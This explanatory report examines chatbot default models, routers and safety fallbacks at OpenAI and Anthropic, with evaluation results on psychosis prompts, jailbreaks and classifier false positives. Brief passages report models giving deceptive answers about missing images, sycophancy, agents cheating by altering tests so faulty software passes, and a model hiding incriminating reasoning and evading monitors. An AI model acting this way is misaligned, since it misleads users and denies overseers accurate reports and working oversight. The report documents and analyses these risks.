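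Loss of choice appears to have been a separate grievance. Among posts that mentioned it, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. About half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" made rights claims, but there were only 31 such posts. Lai treats these results as associations because nobody can tell from a post what caused its author to protest.

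The posts came from 381 accounts, so they cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users objected. But the campaign lasted for months. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026.

Many of these users had probably never chosen GPT-4o. Wu calculates that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 of its 641 days in the product, longer than any other model in the calculation, which excludes the original one. People got to know GPT-4o because OpenAI had made it the default, and they then judged its successor against it. Their resistance to the new default seems to contradict research on defaults, but it may have been partly a lasting effect of the old one.

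Removing a model is a stronger intervention than changing a default, so GPT-4o's use after it returned to the picker is a better test of whether people keep the default. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by late January 2026.

That figure understates the size of the group, because OpenAI counted all users although only subscribers could select the model. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Some former supporters may also have moved to newer models that OpenAI had made warmer in response to their complaints. Even so, the model had been the default for well over a year, and few people chose it once they had to pay for it and select it themselves. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before withdrawing it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users as "revolting" again.

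### Paying users often leave the default model

By contrast, in a sample of conversations from 5 to 12 February, Anthropic (2026) found that 51% of usage on paid Claude.ai accounts went to Opus, its most capable class of model at the time. The default was Sonnet, a cheaper class, so somebody had selected the model for at least half of this usage.

Anthropic counted usage, not people, so its data do not show that half of the subscribers changed the default. If a fifth of subscribers always chose Opus and each had four times as many conversations as each of the other subscribers, Opus would account for half of all conversations. The sample week also coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, so more people than usual may have wanted to try Opus.

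Many subscribers chose a model to suit the task instead of simply accepting the default. On paid accounts, they used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical work but 45% of educational work. Across Claude.ai, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that American workers typically earn for the task. Users may choose Opus because it performs better on difficult work, or return to Sonnet for easy work to save their usage allowance.

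Among customers of Anthropic's API, the same $10 difference was associated with a rise of 2.8 points, nearly twice as large. These customers have to specify a model and pay for each request, so they are closer to making an active choice than to accepting a default.

A high share of users on the default may reveal little about their preferences. In June 2026, GitHub made automatic model selection the default and only option on the Free and Student plans of Copilot, its programming assistant (*Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans*, 2026). Every user on those plans now keeps the default, whether or not they would choose it.

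The general research on defaults seems to apply best to people who use a chatbot for free and have no strong view about models. Almost none of them used a reasoning model daily until OpenAI's router began choosing one for them. The default model influences subscribers with demanding work less, at least when they can easily switch to a better-known and more capable one.

Even experts may treat reasoning effort differently from model choice. Models have names, reputations and launches, while an effort level is a word such as "medium", and it is hard to tell from a single answer how much a lower level reduces quality. Claude Code's users work with AI for a living and saw repeated notices about the setting, yet most of them kept Anthropic's default.

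## Does the default model change how safe the answers are?

The default model can change how safe the answers are because the available models and settings differ in safety, sometimes by a lot. The model that makes the fewest factual errors may not respond best to a person in distress, so a company that chooses a default is also choosing which risks to reduce.

The best-known comparison, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, concerns psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality. Some news reports misread its main number.

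### How ChatGPT answered psychotic messages

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send to ChatGPT. The messages covered five types of symptom from a clinical interview that assesses psychosis risk: delusions, suspiciousness, grandiose ideas, hallucinations and disorganised communication. The researchers also wrote a control for each message, with similar length and structure but no psychotic content.

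The Washington Times (2026) describes one of the message pairs. In the psychotic message, a woman suspects that a clone has replaced her husband, while in the control she wants to confront him about a possible affair. ChatGPT offered to "help you spot the clues" in response to the first message and expressed sympathy in response to the second.

On 28 and 29 August 2025, Shen and colleagues sent each of the 158 messages once, in a new conversation, to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users, which included OpenAI's router; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. They scored a reply 0 if it was completely appropriate, 1 if somewhat appropriate and 2 if completely inappropriate. When the two ratings differed by one point, the team used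 the more favourable one, so the results may slightly overstate how appropriate the replies were.

The table shows how much higher the odds of a worse rating were for psychotic messages than for controls, with each version analysed separately.

| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio, psychotic messages against controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
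| Free | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

All three did much worse on psychotic messages. In an exploratory analysis, grandiose or disorganised messages got inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones did.

### The figure of 26

The study's main analysis put all three versions into one statistical model, which gave the free version a lower odds ratio of 25.84 (interval 12.45 to 53.66). Headlines rounded this to "26 times". The title of Dolan's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (2026) does not specify the comparison, but Dolan explains in the article that it is with the control messages. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that the comparison was with the paid version. The Washington Times applied the figure to ChatGPT as a whole.

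The preprint shows that the figure of 26 compares psychotic messages with control messages, both sent to the free version. NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users' Psychotic Ideations*, a clinicians' summary of the published paper, describes it the same way.

GPT-5 Auto's odds ratio was 0.33 times the free version's (interval 0.16 to 0.68), or about 8.5. By this measure, the extra risk associated with psychotic content was about three times as large in the free version.

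Even "three times" can mislead, because odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose that 5% of replies to the control messages fell short in each version. Replies that the clinicians rated only "somewhat appropriate" count as falling short here. The odds are then 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 25.84 gives odds of 1.36 for psychotic messages in the free version, which is a probability of 58%. The same calculation for GPT-5 Auto gives 31%. With the assumed 5% rate, the free version would fall short on psychotic messages a little less than twice as often as the paid one, and about 12 times as often as it did on control messages.

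The gap between the free version and GPT-5 Auto is still large enough to matter. The ratio of 0.33 compares the two directly, and its whole confidence interval is below 1, the value that would mean no difference. The versions' separate confidence intervals overlap, as JAMA Network's press release notes, but that can happen even when there is a real difference. The estimate for GPT-5 Auto was lower than the one for GPT-4o, but Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said that they found no meaningful difference between the two. The 79 pairs of messages may be too few to detect a moderate improvement.

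The cause of the gap is less clear. Shen and colleagues tested products, which can differ in model, routing and hidden instructions. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 as the default for logged-in users, so someone without an account may have had a different model from a logged-in free user. The study is therefore evidence about the free product of August 2025, and only indirect evidence about fast models.

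Jutla expects that the study underestimates the problem, because it tested only single messages, while many of the reported cases of psychosis involved very long conversations. According to the technology news site 404 Media, another research team has since tested longer conversations by simulating a user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team examined the replies at the start, after 50 turns and after 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for well over a year, so on this evidence a change of default could have helped some vulnerable users who never opened the model picker.

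### Fast and reasoning models from the same family

OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a document about a model's capabilities and safety tests, with its major models. Three of them report test results for a fast model and a reasoning model side by side: the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

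The table uses three of OpenAI's tests. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. For HealthBench Hard, OpenAI scores replies in difficult health conversations against a list of points that a good reply should cover. The mental health test uses conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policy.

| Models | Test | Fast model | Reasoning model |
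|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | SimpleQA, wrong answers (lower is better) | 47% | 40% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | HealthBench Hard | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Mental health | 25.1% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5, after an October update to the fast model | Mental health | 94.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Mental health | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | HealthBench Hard | 17.2% | 42.0% |
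| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Mental health | 99.5% | 91.5% |

The reasoning model scored more than 20 points higher than the fast model on difficult health questions, both at the launch of GPT-5 and with GPT-5.2. Part of that lead could come from longer answers, which have more chances to cover the points on the grading list. In 2026 OpenAI began deducting 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard for every 500 extra characters to correct for this. At that rate, length would explain the whole difference only if GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies were about 3,200 characters longer than the fast model's. The fast models' replies averaged around 2,000 characters, so length probably explains only part of the lead.

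The reasoning models also resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, more consistently. In August 2025, GPT-5's fast model gave a safe reply to 68% of them and the reasoning model to 97%. The fast model had caught up by GPT-5.1 but fell behind again with GPT-5.2, when it scored 88% and the reasoning model 98% on a slightly different set of prompts. OpenAI attributed some of the fast model's drop to grading errors.

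On mental health, the fast model went from less safe than the reasoning model to safer within two months. At launch, the reasoning model was the better choice for a user with delusions, though it still broke OpenAI's policy in more than half of the test conversations. After the October update, the fast model broke the policy in about 6% of test conversations. A subscriber who switched to the reasoning model for more careful answers after that update would have been less safe on this risk.

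The reversal came from training, so it doesn't show that reasoning is bad for people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, and its reasoning models improved later. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of thinking for longer, because the fast and reasoning versions were separately trained models. In ChatGPT today, GPT-6 Sol serves every level from Instant to Extra High, so the settings may respond more similarly than GPT-5's two models did.

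For factual questions, how often a model declines to answer instead of answering wrongly can matter as much as how often it is right. GPT-5's fast model answered 46% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 47% wrongly, so it declined about 7%. The reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong, but it was no more likely to decline when it didn't produce the correct answer. Of the questions each model failed to get right, the fast one answered 87% wrongly instead of declining, and the reasoning one 89%.

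A smaller reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, answered far fewer questions correctly, only 22%. But it declined to answer about half the questions and got only 26% wrong. At the time, OpenAI switched people to mini models when they reached their usage limits. A user switched from the full reasoning model to the mini version would have received fewer correct answers but also fewer false ones, at least on questions like these.

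### Cases where more reasoning did not help

GPT-5.2 Thinking was much more likely than its predecessor to invent an answer about a missing image. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and checked whether the models still tried to answer. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave a deceptive answer 34% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 89%. With looser instructions, the newer model's rate was 54%. OpenAI says the model prioritised following the format over admitting that it could not answer. This behaviour could put someone at risk if they asked for a medicine dose "as a number only" and their photo of the label failed to upload.

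These figures show that reasoning did not prevent the problem, but it is unclear whether reasoning made it worse, because OpenAI did not publish results from the same test for the fast model.

The evidence that more reasoning increases risk is clearer for misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that the company rated the model "High" for cybersecurity capability because of its results at "xhigh" reasoning effort. ChatGPT ran the same model at low effort. Extra reasoning that helps a programmer find a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it, so OpenAI added safeguards to the model.

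In an independent test, *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) used OpenAI's API to generate 1,320 short health conversations in March 2026, divided equally among GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 Thinking and the chat version of GPT-5.2. The newer models gave longer answers in a colder tone than GPT-4o, and an automatic classifier detected more bias in them. None of the three models' answers were easy enough to meet the reading level recommended for patients.

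The coldness may matter to a frightened patient, but the result on bias is weak. The classifier gave high scores to most answers from every model, and three of its six categories concerned length, repetition and style. Scherr also treated GPT-4o as the free tier, although for months only paying subscribers had been able to select it, so the comparison is better read as an old default against newer models. Scherr didn't check whether the advice was correct.

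Reasoning also has a safety benefit that users never see, which is that developers can monitor the intermediate steps for signs of deception. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5, this monitoring generally worked better when the model reasoned for longer. The benefit may be shrinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

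### Guessing and cheating by the newest models

Models from different companies can also do well on one kind of risk and badly on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and measures how often they guess on the ones they cannot answer correctly. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

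These rates don't measure how much each model knows. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about seven, but it leaves 53 questions unanswered. No answer is usually safer than a false one for someone asking about a drug interaction, provided that they then ask a pharmacist, though someone looking for the name of a film may prefer the guess.

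GPT-6.2 Astra performs very differently in tests of AI agents. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on their tasks, which usually means faking success, for example by altering a test so that faulty software passes it. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

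An office that uses AI mainly to carry out tasks would have good reason to make Astra its default. A service that answers factual questions from the public would have reason to choose another model or give Astra a search tool. The choice matters even among one company's models, since Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google's Flash models are its faster and cheaper ones, which products often use as defaults, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is also older than Gemini 4 Neon.

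None of these results measures what an ordinary user gets from a default setting. Artificial Analysis tested Astra and Opus at maximum effort, and Carbon at high effort. A ChatGPT subscriber using the Medium setting usually has a different model as well, and most free users can't select Astra.

### Results that go out of date

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, five weeks after Shen and colleagues ran their tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that compliance on the mental health test rose from 27% to 93%. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released at least two more versions by the time the study appeared in March. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May and gave free users GPT-5.6 Luna in August.

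The study is now better evidence that a free and a paid product can differ in safety than of how much they differ. Sending the same 158 messages to each new default would be more useful. OpenAI built its own mental health test around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and a model can improve on those without improving equally on messages that clinicians wrote independently.

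New defaults can also be worse in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. But the share of acceptable replies fell from 87% to 70% on requests for gore, and from 86% to 81% on requests for sexual content. These figures are for the model alone, and OpenAI adds a separate safeguard against graphic sexual content in ChatGPT. With the October update, wrong answers on SimpleQA also rose from 49% to 52%.

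The tests change along with the models. In its October document, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5's fast model at 51% for avoiding unhealthy emotional dependence, but in November it scored the same version at 69%. OpenAI now warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, so a reader can't compare a fast model's score from one document with a reasoning model's from another.

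### A better average can hide rare failures

Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 involve signs of psychosis. The old default model gives a bad answer in 10% of all conversations, including 100 of those 1,000. A new default gives a bad answer in 5% of ordinary conversations but in half of those with signs of psychosis. The new model's overall rate of bad answers is about half the old model's, but the number of bad answers in conversations with signs of psychosis rises from 100 to 500.

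Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 may have had a milder effect. In early measurements on live traffic, OpenAI found that *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. That is a large benefit for people who never chose a model. But three weeks after the launch, Shen and colleagues could not detect an improvement from the old paid default to the new one in replies to psychotic messages, where agreeing with the user can do the most harm.

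Similarly, GPT-5.2 Thinking was much worse than GPT-5.1 Thinking at reporting that an image was missing, although its rate of deception on ordinary traffic was lower, at 1.6% compared with 7.7%.

A small drop in a high success rate can also hide a large rise in failures. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's score for resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, which is about 18 times as high. For an agent that reads thousands of emails, the failure rate is the more informative figure.

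Rare failures can be concentrated in a small group. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there. They found that AI-linked psychosis was rare overall and most common among patients in their first psychotic episode (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). These patients made up 61% of the cases (Dolan, *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, 2026).

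People in a first episode of psychosis often have no diagnosis yet, and someone who believes a delusion has no reason to look for a model that will challenge it. A warning in the settings or a safer option in the model picker is therefore unlikely to help them much. They depend on how the default model responds, or on whether the system detects their distress and sends the conversation to a model that handles it better.

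## How does a router decide which model answers?

A router chooses a model before any model has answered, so it relies on predictions. In capability routing, it predicts how good each model's answer would be and what it would cost. In safety routing, a classifier estimates how likely a request is to be dangerous or to come from someone in distress, and the system switches models if the estimate is high enough.

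### The routing rule

Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Router*, give the usual rule for capability routing as a formula:

S = (1 − λ)Q − λC

Q is the predicted quality of a model's answer, C is the cost of producing it, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much cost matters. The router calculates a score, S, for each model and sends the request to the one with the highest score. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) uses an equivalent rule in which Q is the predicted chance of a correct answer.

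Dividing the formula by 1 − λ doesn't change which model wins, and it gives a simpler version:

score = Q − pC

Here p = λ ÷ (1 − λ) is the weight the router gives each unit of cost. A chatbot company can include delay in C, because a slow answer takes up the user's time.

Suppose a router has to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for the question about taking two medicines together. It predicts an 80% chance of an acceptable answer from the fast model and 95% from the reasoning model. On a scale that combines money and delay, the fast model costs 0.1 and the reasoning model 0.6. With p at 0.2, the scores are:

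fast model: 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78

reasoning model: 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.83

The request goes to the reasoning model. If the company raises p to 0.4, the scores become 0.76 and 0.71, and the same request goes to the fast model.

The router picks the reasoning model only if doing so raises the predicted quality by more than p times the extra cost. The extra cost here is 0.5, so the threshold is 10 percentage points when p is 0.2 and 20 points when p is 0.4. The table applies this rule to 1,000 imaginary requests.

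| Requests | Predicted gain from the reasoning model | Model used at p = 0.2 | Model used at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 easy questions | 2 points | Fast | Fast |
| 250 questions like the one about medicines | 15 points | Reasoning | Fast |
| 150 hard questions | 30 points | Reasoning | Reasoning |

Doubling the price, p, cuts the reasoning model's share from 40% to 15%. If the predictions are right, it also produces about 38 more unacceptable answers. The app, its menus and its model names stay the same, so a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the router's prediction was wrong or the company raised p.

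The broken switcher at GPT-5's launch caused an accidental shift of this kind. ACS's *OpenAI changing ChatGPT 5 after user backlash* reports that Altman admitted "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Users noticed that failure, but a small change in p might only look like a few more bad answers than usual.

Companies have a strong financial reason to raise the price. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give an example with hypothetical prices, where a strong model costs 25 times as much per request as a cheap one. Sending 5% of requests to the strong model makes the bill 11.4 times smaller than sending all of them there, and sending 2% makes it 16.9 times smaller. Moving three more requests in every 100 to the cheap model therefore cuts the remaining bill by about a third.

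The saving can be much smaller when hard requests are also long. If the 2% of requests sent to the strong model each used 100 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) as the others, routing would cut the bill by only about a third. Those requests would make up 98% of the remaining bill, so nearly all further savings would have to come from the requests that most need the strong model.

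### How routers predict quality

One method, called a cascade, sends the question to a cheap model first and to a stronger one only if the first answer seems inadequate. Xue and colleagues point out that this can require several model calls and delay the answer. RouteLLM, an influential router from 2024, was instead trained on people's votes between pairs of answers to predict when a weaker model would be good enough.

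Some newer routers compare each request with past ones. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) describes UniRoute, a 2025 system that sorts past requests into groups and records how often each model answers incorrectly in each group. When a new request arrives, UniRoute finds the group that matches it best and chooses a model by weighing each model's error rate in that group against its cost.

*VDAR-Router* (2026) uses a language model to describe which skills a request needs and at what level. It then looks up how the candidate models did on past requests with similar descriptions. This could help tell apart questions that share most of their words but differ in difficulty, such as asking for the usual dose of a medicine for a healthy adult and for an adult with kidney disease.

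Xue and colleagues built a router that chooses a length limit for the answer as well as a model. A strong model limited to a short answer sometimes beats a weaker model that writes a long one for the same cost. They collected answers from 15 models to questions from six benchmarks (standard test sets), each under several length limits, and trained small neural networks to predict the answer quality for each combination of model and length limit. Their router matched the quality of existing routers at a fifth to a quarter of the cost.

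An AI judge scored those answers. Its ratings correlated at 0.82 with human annotators' ratings on a sample of 500, which is good but leaves room for error on any one question. The router can learn to allow longer answers when short ones score badly, but only if the judge detects what the short ones left out. The judge could easily overlook a missing warning about a rare side effect.

*RouteJudge* (2026) criticises the field for testing routers mainly on fixed benchmarks. A router can pick the model with the best benchmark score and still make a choice users dislike, because users weigh quality, cost and delay differently. Using a single p for everybody also ignores these differences.

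A router can also predict success rates accurately and still be useless. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a strong one that is right 99% of the time, with nothing to show which requests the cheap model will get wrong. A router that predicts 90% for the cheap model on every request is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning its predictions match how often the model succeeds, but it can't separate easy requests from hard ones. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it would have to send 89% of requests to the strong model, which would save almost nothing. A company that wants to show its router works should therefore report how quality changes as more requests go to the cheap model.

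An overall quality target, like an average safety score, can hide failures that affect only a few people. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the strong model is always right and the cheap one is right 99% of the time, but all of the cheap model's errors are on one type of question about drug interactions. A router that sends every question to the cheap model meets a target of 99% of the strong model's quality, but everyone who asks that type of question gets a wrong answer. Speakers of minority languages face a similar risk if most of the router's training data is in other languages.

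Elbakoury and colleagues suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of requests, or always sending certain types of request to the strong model. Both options reduce the savings, and the company has to decide in advance which groups to protect and to measure quality in each. A fixed rule is probably the better choice for medical requests because it doesn't depend on the router's estimate of difficulty, though the system would still have to recognise the topic.

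### What OpenAI said about its own router

According to OpenAI, the GPT-5 router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and the user's explicit intent, such as an instruction to "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on data about when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct.

All of these signals have gaps. Free users had no model picker at launch, so the data on switching presumably came from subscribers, who may ask different questions from free users. People can prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and somebody with a delusion may prefer the model that encourages it. Correctness is easiest to measure in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, and much harder in marriage advice.

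OpenAI's list leaves out cost and delay, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the router had a price term like p or how large that term was. The router also seemed to judge difficulty inconsistently. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called its judgements "somewhat arbitrary". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, by thezvi, quotes his report that GPT-5 treated one hard problem as easy about two thirds of the time. So two people who sent the same request could get answers from different models.

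Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) suggested in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that OpenAI could also route requests by their commercial value. A question about why the sky is blue would go to a small model, while a request for a drink-driving lawyer could justify $50 of computing because the referral might earn OpenAI a fee. This was speculation by market analysts, and OpenAI did not list commercial value among the router's signals. If a company did route this way, people with profitable questions could get better answers than people with equally hard questions about a bereavement, for example.

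### ChatGPT's switch for people in distress

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, for example when its system detected signs of acute distress. It would do this whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's reason was that its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests.

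By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that it routed each message separately and that each switch was temporary. If somebody asked for a recipe, then wrote that they felt hopeless, and then returned to the recipe, the system might send only the second message to another model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but one complaint from users was that it didn't notify them automatically.

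Within weeks, the October update put GPT-5's fast model ahead of its reasoning model in OpenAI's mental health test. A router that kept sending distressed users to the original reasoning model would then have given them worse answers by that measure. But Turley said that such messages might go either to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for these conversations.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it ended this routing for Free and Go users in the December rollback because its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety tests. OpenAI's mental health results support this, but they don't show that the default model handles every kind of distress well. OpenAI could have kept the classifier and sent these conversations to a different model, for example one trained specifically for them.

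### Codex and suspected cyber misuse

In Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI used safety routing to give possible attackers a less capable model, whereas in ChatGPT the aim was to give distressed users a more careful answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model classifies it as low-risk, high-risk but potentially legitimate, or plainly harmful. OpenAI uses the result to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track each account's risk over time.

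*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the less capable model was GPT-5.2. Codex notified users when it switched models, and the model's name appeared in the records of API responses. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the restriction expired or the user verified their identity. A programmer might therefore get the weaker model for an unrelated task because of earlier requests.

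Many of the flags were probably wrong. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. It caught 88.8% of the risky model responses, and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted these false positives because it thought missing a dangerous request was worse. The proportions could be quite different in everyday use, since the test contained an unusual number of borderline cases.

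OpenAI changed the design for GPT-5.6. According to an OpenAI help page written before those models reached ChatGPT, Codex displays a message when a request needs extra safety checks. The user can wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models through this control. Frequent risky requests can lead to temporary checks on everything the account sends to the stronger models.

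OpenAI may return an error or suspend access for programmers who use its specialised cybersecurity models through the API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a suspension can apply to a whole organisation if its software doesn't give each user a separate identifier. One customer's requests could therefore interrupt the service for all the organisation's other customers.

### Claude's fallbacks

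Anthropic uses fallbacks for its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and for Fable 5 and 5.1, which belong to a more capable line. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text that the user didn't write, such as a paragraph in an attached research paper, can therefore trigger a switch.

The table combines two companion Anthropic pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

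| Type of request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building an exploit | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as some virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing the most advanced language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | May switch to an Opus model | Blocked, with no fallback |

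The same subject can trigger a switch on one model but not on another. Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that pose the greatest risk.

When Claude switches models, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The model picker then stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation, whereas ChatGPT routes each message separately. The user can switch back, but the same classifiers may trigger another fallback as long as the original request remains in the conversation.

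Users can turn off automatic switching with a setting called "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. When it is off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can revise the message or manually send it to a less capable model. The classifiers still run, so the user gains control over the replacement model but not over flagging.

The API has the opposite default, returning a refusal with no other model answering unless the developer sets up fallbacks. This lets developers control which models their customers use, which is helpful if they have tested their product on only one. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, and contains no text if the classifier acts before the model starts to write. A pharmacy chain's chatbot could show a customer a blank message if its programmers hadn't planned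 for this.

Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or choose up to three themselves. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids repeated refusals. Each response to the developer's software identifies the model that answered, but customers see this only if the developer displays it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

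Even an accurate classifier produces mostly wrong flags when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it checks one million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

right flags = 100 × 0.99 = 99

wrong flags = 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000

Only about 2% of the flags are right, even though the classifier is right about more than 99% of all requests. Statisticians call this the *base-rate problem*, because the share of correct flags depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, about two thirds of the same classifier's flags would be right.

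Now suppose the company cuts wrong flags by 85% and still catches 99 harmful requests. Wrong flags fall from about 5,000 to 750, so about 12% of all flags are correct. Seven or eight harmless requests are still flagged for each harmful one.

OpenAI's two-stage monitor for Codex eases this problem. Its first stage removes most requests that have nothing to do with cybersecurity, so harmful requests make up a larger share of those that reach the second. A false positive also does less harm when it leads to a fallback rather than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Companies that use fallbacks can therefore flag more requests, although the harm adds up for somebody whose work triggers them every day.

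When Anthropic released Fable 5, it intentionally blocked almost all biology questions at first, including many that were almost certainly harmless, and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this let the company release the model for other subjects straight away, instead of delaying it for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

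In August 2026, Anthropic replaced that classifier with a more precise one, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests across its products. To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. Fable 5 could then answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

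Anthropic's 85% figure is the reduction in all biology fallbacks, while the example reduced only the wrong ones. If harmful requests are as rare as in the example, the two reductions are almost the same, because cutting all 5,099 flags by 85% would remove 4,334, of which at most 99 could have been correct.

For the same reason, however, the total number of fallbacks is almost useless for judging whether the classifier still catches dangerous requests. It could miss all 99 and the total would hardly change. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and *dual-use* content (content with both beneficial and dangerous uses), but it gave no figure for this in the announcement. Detection rates from before and after the update would be better evidence about safety than the 85%.

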